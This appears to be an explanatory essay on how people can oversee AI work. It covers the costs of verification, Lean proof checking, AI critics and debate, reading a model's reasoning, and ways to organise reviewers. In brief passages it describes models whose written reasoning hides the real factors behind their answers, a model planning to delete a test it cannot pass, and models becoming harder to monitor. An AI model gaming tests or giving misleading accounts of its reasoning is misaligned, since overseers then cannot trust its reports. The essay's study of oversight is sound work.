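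Suppose a detective takes eight hours to read a file and summarise it. If AI writes the summary, checking each of its statements against the file takes one hour. Checking that it omits nothing important means reading the whole file, which takes six hours. In 48 hours, the detective could write six summaries, check eight AI summaries thoroughly, or check 48 only for false statements. With thorough checking, AI makes the detective only a third more productive.

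The example supports the trade-off, but Relins and Birks go too far in calling the AI's contribution redundant if the reviewer could derive the analysis. A reviewer who could do the analysis may still save time by checking a finished version, depending on how much faster checking is.

A police force could also reserve thorough checks for the summaries that matter most. Relins and Birks object that nobody can reliably pick these out in advance. A summary of an incident looks routine until a supervisor reads it to decide whether somebody needs protection. This is a good objection to sorting summaries when the AI writes them, but a weaker one to requiring the supervisor to go back to the file before making such a decision. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific policing tasks.

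### When checking is easier than doing

The obvious reply to the argument from policing is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 is right. That answer comes with all the evidence needed to check it, while most work comes with only some of it.

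| Task | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shortest route through 50 towns | The route visits every town | No shorter route exists |
| Summarise a case file | Each statement appears in the file | Nothing important is missing |
| Write a program | It passes the tests | It works in situations nobody tested |
| Forecast a pension fund's costs in 20 years | The sums add up | The assumptions are right |

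An overseer can reject an output after finding one false statement or failed test, but confirming that it is good often requires ruling out everything that could be wrong with it, which can take as long as doing the task. Checking therefore works well for tasks where a correct answer is easy to confirm, and for catching certain kinds of bad answer in other tasks. It works poorly for summaries, forecasts and advice, where the worst faults are often omissions or bad assumptions.

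Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written programs that passed automatic tests were often still unfit for use, and someone had to read the programs to find this out. So programming supports the reply less than it seems to, even though a computer can run the tests.

### The economics of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on the difference between doing and checking. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They use four main terms:

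- The **cost to automate** is what it costs to have AI do a task. It falls as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates.
- The **cost to verify** is what it costs people to confirm that the AI did the task properly. Human time and experience limit how far it can fall, as does the wait for results to show whether the work was good.
- The **measurability gap** is the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify.
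- The **verifiable share** is the part of the AI work in use that people can afford to verify.

The detective has time to check eight summaries thoroughly. If the AI becomes ten times faster and writes 160 summaries instead of 16, the share the detective can check falls from half to 5%. Catalini and colleagues think the share of work that people can verify will shrink across the economy too, because the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify.

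The two costs give four zones of work. The names in the table are theirs, and the examples are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: converting files to another format | Runaway Risk Zone: a 20-year forecast |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: fixing a leak in an old house | Pure Tacit Zone: building trust between rival departments |

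Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone because companies there can profit from using work that nobody has verified. Suppose a company earns $100 from each AI-written report, and a check that would catch any error costs $80. One report in 50 contains an error that does $20,000 of damage, but the company pays only a tenth of that and its customers bear the rest. The average damage is $400 per report, of which the company pays $40. It makes $60 on an unchecked report and $20 on a checked one, so it skips the check. When customers' losses are included, each unchecked report does an average of $300 more harm than good. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would check every report, which is why Catalini and colleagues want stricter liability rules.

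They also expect people to become less able to verify AI output, because fewer juniors will become experts and because experts help train their own replacements by writing down what they know. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

Several of the theory's assumptions don't hold everywhere. Companies don't always pass their losses on to others. For example, a business whose own accounting software fails pays for most of the damage, so it has good reason to check. Liability rules also differ between countries and industries.

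A widening gap is also less harmful if the unverified work is mostly good. At the software company He and colleagues studied, far more code changes went without human review, but developers did not have to undo a larger share of them. Catalini and colleagues could reply that hidden faults take time to appear. Settling this would require carefully inspecting a sample of the unreviewed changes.

Their most important assumption is that human limits will keep verification slow and difficult. That is plausible for a 20-year forecast, which can't be checked until the 20 years have passed. But in mathematics, much of the work of verification is rapidly becoming easier.

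### What a proof checker leaves to people

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which implies that waves can focus very strongly only for brief moments. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Yang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and that a version of the proof in Lean was ready the next day.

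Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify them mechanically. The proof's length and the elegance of its writing don't affect the accuracy of the check. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of an earlier OpenAI proof.

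Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts a long time. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result from the 1990s, in 11 days. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. The start-up Axiom Math translated another proof, which ran to tens of thousands of pages and which no single person had fully understood. It found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that human reviewers had presumably read before publication.

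Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a company's income minus its spending never falls below zero, and writes both as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement is then true of every company, even one that spends more than it earns, so the proof is useless even though every step is correct.

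A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but this can be far less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's October results narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which affects how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a trick. This very strongly supports the reply that checking can be easier than doing, because a mathematician who couldn't have found the proof, or even followed it, can still check what it proves.

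A formal proof may cover less than the paper it comes with. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, spaces that can be deformed into the standard sphere but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the proof checker Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, and a reader who sees only that "Lean checked it" could easily think Lean checked both results.

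Between a third and 42% of OpenAI's results of 6 October had a complete formal proof, depending on who counted. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the others "could have issues". Within four days, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. They also wrote at the time that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

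Even a correct proof of the right statement may leave mathematicians with a lot to work out. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that mathematicians had urged AI companies to make their results understandable to people. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof, calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

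The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Hundreds of papers had assumed it to argue that other problems were hard. Even if their reasoning is sound, they no longer give a reason to think those problems are hard. Yang reports that researchers must now reconsider how much faster many tasks could become, and that finding the faster methods will take much more work. Two of the three experts OpenAI asked to lead this effort had helped formulate the hypothesis.

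People need this understanding if they have to teach the subject, choose the next problem or judge whether a result matters. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct can rely on the checker.

### Papers their authors may not understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made authors' understanding part of its review process. Its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. They worry about a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

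The rules for the 2027 conference are an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the paper.
- Submissions are public.
- Every paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use.

The video requirement is STOC's most interesting rule for human oversight. *Author Video Instructions* asks for a 20 to 30 minute talk on the problem, the main ideas and the difficult parts of the proof. An author must appear on camera and give the talk themselves, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

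Asking an author to explain a proof in a talk takes fairly little of the reviewers' time and tests the author's understanding, which a proof checker can't measure. But an author could cheat by rehearsing an explanation that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take much more of the reviewers' time. A good talk also doesn't show that the proof is correct, because someone can understand an argument well and still miss a mistake in it.

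Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit of five papers per author. The public list from STOC shows 1,665 for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences and above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers expected. There might have been more without the limit, which affects only unusually productive authors. If three of the selection committee's 99 members read each paper without outside help, each member would have about 50 to read.

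### AI that helps people check AI

If people can't keep up with an AI's work, another AI can help them find faults in it. This critic is most useful when it makes specific claims that a person can test. A programmer reading 2,000 lines of code may not notice that the program crashes when a list is empty, but can confirm it in a minute once the critic points it out.

Early experiments with AI critics were encouraging. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw AI-written criticisms of it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also invented bugs. People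 working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out its mistakes.

STOC tried a similar tool for its 2026 conference. *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* offered authors comments from a version of Google's Gemini model, partly to find technical mistakes before they submitted their papers.

A critic that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the work may be sound or the critic may have missed a fault. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

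The evidence for debate is mixed. Most of the main experiments tested judges on questions about stories they hadn't read in full.

| Experiment | Judges' accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), human debaters | 84% | 74% with one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), AI debaters and human judges | 88% | 60% with no help |
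| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), AI debaters and AI judges | 76% | 48% with no help |

An earlier experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in which judges had little time and saw only short exchanges, found no benefit from debate. Debaters in the later experiment had more room to quote the story and answer each other, which may explain the different results, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

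These judges lacked information rather than ability. Anyone who can read could have answered the questions from the story, and a debater could settle a point by quoting it. A person overseeing a more capable AI may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat answering directly when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

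Palod and colleagues' study of AI explanations came closer to testing a gap in ability between overseer and AI, because most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. After reading arguments for and against an answer, a simple form of debate, they judged it only slightly better than they would have by guessing. The models in all these experiments are old or small by current standards. Better debaters might explain difficult points more clearly or make wrong answers more convincing.

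Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots also applies to debate. If both debaters make the same mistake, neither will point it out, so the judge hears no disagreement about it. The same problem can affect software that approves an agent's commands. Proof checkers avoid much of it because they apply fixed rules instead of relying on another model's judgement.

### Reading a model's reasoning

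An overseer who can't judge an answer might still learn something from how the model reached it. Many models write out their reasoning, and a reviewer could check it for a bad assumption or a sign that the model is ignoring its instructions. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Relins and Birks cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave coherent explanations that often left out the factors behind their answers. They also cite a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues that found such explanations in ordinary use.

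Written reasoning can still be useful to an overseer. If a model writes that it plans to delete a test it can't pass, the overseer has good reason to stop it. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

Some researchers try to read a model's internal activity instead. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person, but new tools translate them into ordinary sentences about what the model seems to be representing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but are finding it more tractable to translate its activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on such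 tools, though the team does not think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

A translation is itself an AI output that somebody has to validate, and an overseer can't do that by looking at the numbers. Researchers can test a translator by training a model to hide a fact it knows and seeing whether the translation reveals it. Success would show that the translator can uncover that kind of secret, but it would be weaker evidence that it can uncover something a capable model is hiding that nobody planted.

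## Designing tasks so that people can oversee them

Overseers often fail because of how their work is organised, so reorganising it may prevent some failures. Researchers have run experiments on a few remedies, such as having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Other remedies, including random audits, planted errors and job rotation, are supported mainly by argument.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

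An overseer must be able to see what matters and judge it, and must have the power to act and a reason to care. Oversight can fail if one of these is missing. The helmsmen on the USS John S. McCain couldn't see which station was steering the ship. The physicians who answered dermatology questions saw the AI's answers and sources but often couldn't tell when to believe them. Polish employment advisers could formally change an algorithm's decisions, but some of their managers discouraged it. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment had little financial reason to reject discriminatory advice.

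Gaube and colleagues break some of these conditions down further. To monitor a system, overseers need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and an option with acceptable drawbacks. For example, a radiologist may be allowed to switch off a faulty program but have no other way to get through the night's scans.

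Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. One loop can sit inside another. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist goes through the loop for a single patient, while other staff go through it with data from many patients.

| Step | Radiologist, for one scan | Hospital, over many scans |
|---|---|---|
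| Monitor | Spots a false or missing flag | Safety officers follow trends in the software's performance |
| Assess risk | Judges that the error could harm the patient | Safety officers consider whether patients are getting too much or too little treatment |
| Decide | Chooses to override the software | A committee limits the software to certain groups of patients |
| Intervene | Corrects the report | The clinical lead suspends the software for the affected uses and informs the vendor |

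The outer loop can catch problems that don't show up in one scan, such as a gradual rise in missed bleeds. But it depends on radiologists reporting the errors they correct. If they fix each scan's report without telling the safety officers about the error, the officers may think the software is working well.

The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields. The researchers turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave problems to the other. The template can therefore help people find gaps in an oversight design, but Gaube and colleagues did not test whether using it reduces harm.

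### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's answer can pull a person's judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this among pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. When the AI's estimate was 10 percentage points higher, the expert's final estimate was about 4 points higher. This happened whether or not the AI's estimate was better than the expert's own, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

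An obvious remedy is to have people record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers immediately, and the others only after making a provisional diagnosis.

Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely changed their answers afterwards. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers immediately did marginally better. Judging first took no extra time, but it made radiologists less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

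In *From Tool to Teammate*, an early version of their diagnosis trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage in judging first. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

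The physicians who judged first gave the AI their answers along with the case, which may have been part of the problem. The transcripts suggested that the AI did not always analyse the case independently, although it had been instructed to. A system that asks for the person's view first should therefore withhold that view from the AI until the AI has answered.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer makes most sense when the person is at least as good as the AI or has evidence that the AI lacks. It also adds little work for radiologists, who have to look at the image anyway. A lawyer who receives an AI-drafted contract would have to draft another one, which would defeat the purpose of using AI. The lawyer could instead list the terms the contract must contain before reading the draft. Recording people's first answers also lets an organisation compare its staff with the AI on the same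 cases, whichever is more accurate.

### Pauses and written reasons

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by delaying the answer or making them ask for it. In the widely cited paper *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace in pictures of meals to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

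| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI did much better on those meals. Across all the meals, people with AI did about equally well with or without forcing functions, which implies that those with forcing functions did slightly worse when the AI was right.

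A more recent experiment found a benefit without this drawback. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just written. Four were sound and four had faults, such as an invented theory with fake references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason.

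Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who did not. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% compared with 81%). The catch rate therefore rose from 35% to 59% without an increase in mistaken rejections. However, many of the reasons were superficial, and the students did this only once. Someone who has to justify 50 decisions a day may soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

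Cognitive forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The functions were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), rates cognitive forcing and second opinions as helpful and displaying the AI's uncertainty as having no effect, but it cites only one or two experiments for each rating.

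### Reviewing a plan or finished work

People have fewer things to approve when they review the plan, and they reject far more of a coding agent's plans than of its commands. But they still have to notice what is wrong with a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions could help. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step.

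Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another considered what would happen if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically clear only in comparison with the "what if" group. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the study found that people who examined assumptions judged the work less accurately than those who had no questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for adding such questions. The group that answered both kinds of questions gave them the highest ratings for helpfulness, so user ratings would have been a poor guide to what worked.

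Reviewers who wait until the work is finished can test it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate. This only suits work that someone can still undo.

Reviewers may also run the wrong tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but those who missed a hidden defect had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and a pause would not have told them what to look for. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

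A better design would show reviewers which evidence would answer the question and make it easy to get. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The screenshots that convinced the university's security analysts made checking easier.

### What three reviewers can cover

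Suppose an AI system produces 2,000 outputs a day, and a proper review of each takes two minutes. Reviewing everything would take about 67 hours a day, which would require 12 people reviewing for six hours each. A team of three could review 540 outputs, or 27%.

Now suppose that 40 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong and that a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs they read. Simple signals, such as a large payment or an unusual request, mark 400 outputs as risky. These 400 include 28 of the wrong outputs, and the other 1,600 include 12. The table shows the average results of four ways to use the team.

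| What the team reviews | Wrong outputs it reads | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 540 random outputs | 11 | 6.5 |
| All 400 risky outputs and 140 random others | 29 | 17.4 |
| The same, with a ten-minute break every hour (400 risky and 50 others) | 28 | 17.0 |
| 270 risky outputs, each read by two people | 19 | 15.9 at most |

Starting with the risky outputs nearly triples the number of errors caught. The team could instead skim all 2,000 outputs, but would have only 32 seconds for each. Skimming would catch more errors than starting with the risky outputs only if reviewers noticed at least 44% of errors at that speed.

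The benefit depends on how well the signals predict errors, and the 140 random outputs are an important check on that. They should contain about one error a day, so if the team starts finding five, the signals are missing too many errors. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend auditing past human decisions and comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions. They base this advice on other research and did not test it.

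People may also choose which outputs to review for reasons unrelated to risk. According to Faas and colleagues, the tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant valued their filter because it let them focus on the most stimulating conversations. That made the work less dull, but the most interesting conversations are not necessarily the most likely to contain a harmful mistake.

The team catches fewer errors overall if two people review each output, because it can cover only half as many outputs. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, together they catch 84% of the errors in the outputs they read, up from 60% for one reviewer, which isn't enough to make up for the lost coverage. The team would do better to save second readings for outputs where a mistake would have extremely serious consequences or the first reader is unsure.

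Breaks, by contrast, do little harm, because they mostly reduce the time spent on low-risk outputs. The team catches 0.4 fewer errors a day if its catch rate stays the same, and may catch more if rested reviewers are more alert. The main drawback is that the team checks a smaller random sample, so it will take longer to notice a problem with the signals.

### Planted errors

The example assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors, but a real team usually wouldn't know its catch rate. The team could measure it by planting errors for reviewers to find, and regulators could use the same method to test compliance. Airport security services already test screeners during normal work by adding false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

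If the team's manager planted ten wrong outputs a day, reading them would take 20 minutes, or less than 2% of the team's time. Over 20 working days, the manager would plant 200. If reviewers caught 120 of them, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers more alert, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

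Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. People may also learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones, especially if the planted ones all look alike. The manager therefore has to keep updating the planted errors with mistakes the AI has made.

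### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend splitting long or high-stakes oversight among several people and rotating staff between tasks. Mackworth's results support shorter shifts for people who watch a screen for rare events, but are weaker evidence about people who read documents. However, anyone who takes over during a long task has to build up situation awareness from scratch.

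Rotation can include doing the same task without AI, which also gives people practice, but it's unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell after their centres introduced AI were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. An employer could test people on unaided cases with known answers and give them more practice if their results get worse.

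### What a better interface can't fix

The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study didn't know whether their comments mattered, and they had no clear standard for how the AI assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another. Others found it hard to decide how much help the assistant should give and asked for shared guidance so that their feedback would be fair.

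An interface can display a standard, show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it. But someone responsible for the course has to decide what the assistant should do, or the decision falls to whichever tutor reads the conversation. Planting errors would not help either, because without a standard nobody can say what counts as an error.

Making oversight more pleasant can also conflict with other goals. Some tutors liked learning from the assistant, but Faas and colleagues warn that someone who learns a subject from an AI may become less able to judge it independently. The tutors also wanted more contact with students, which could make the work more meaningful but would let them see more of what individual students had written.

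### What the organisation has to provide

Some other conditions for oversight also depend on the employer. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules matter only as far as they become part of everyday practice. A rule that every review takes two minutes has little effect if staff know they have to empty the queue by five o'clock. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

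Herrmann describes a choice between using only highly reliable AI and using less reliable AI under strict human oversight. The second option keeps people's knowledge and skills in use, but the employer has to pay for the oversight, which in the staffing example could mean 12 reviewers instead of three. An employer who buys the cheaper, less reliable AI and hires only three reviewers accepts the risk of more errors without the strict oversight meant to catch them.

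Reviewers also need training in the task itself and in the mistakes the AI tends to make. Mitchell and colleagues add that whoever approves an output should not benefit from its approval. A colleague reviewing finished code can meet this condition, but a developer approving their own agent's commands cannot.

Finally, reviewers need protection when they reject an output, because even good reviewers' rejections will often be mistaken. Suppose the team of three wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs. Among the risky outputs, it would reject about 17 wrong ones and 7 correct ones a day. In the random sample, where errors are much rarer, more than four out of five rejections would be mistaken. If a manager blamed staff for every unnecessary rejection, they would soon learn to approve the whole sample. Reviewers therefore need to know that a reasonable rejection won't count against them, even if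 the output was correct.
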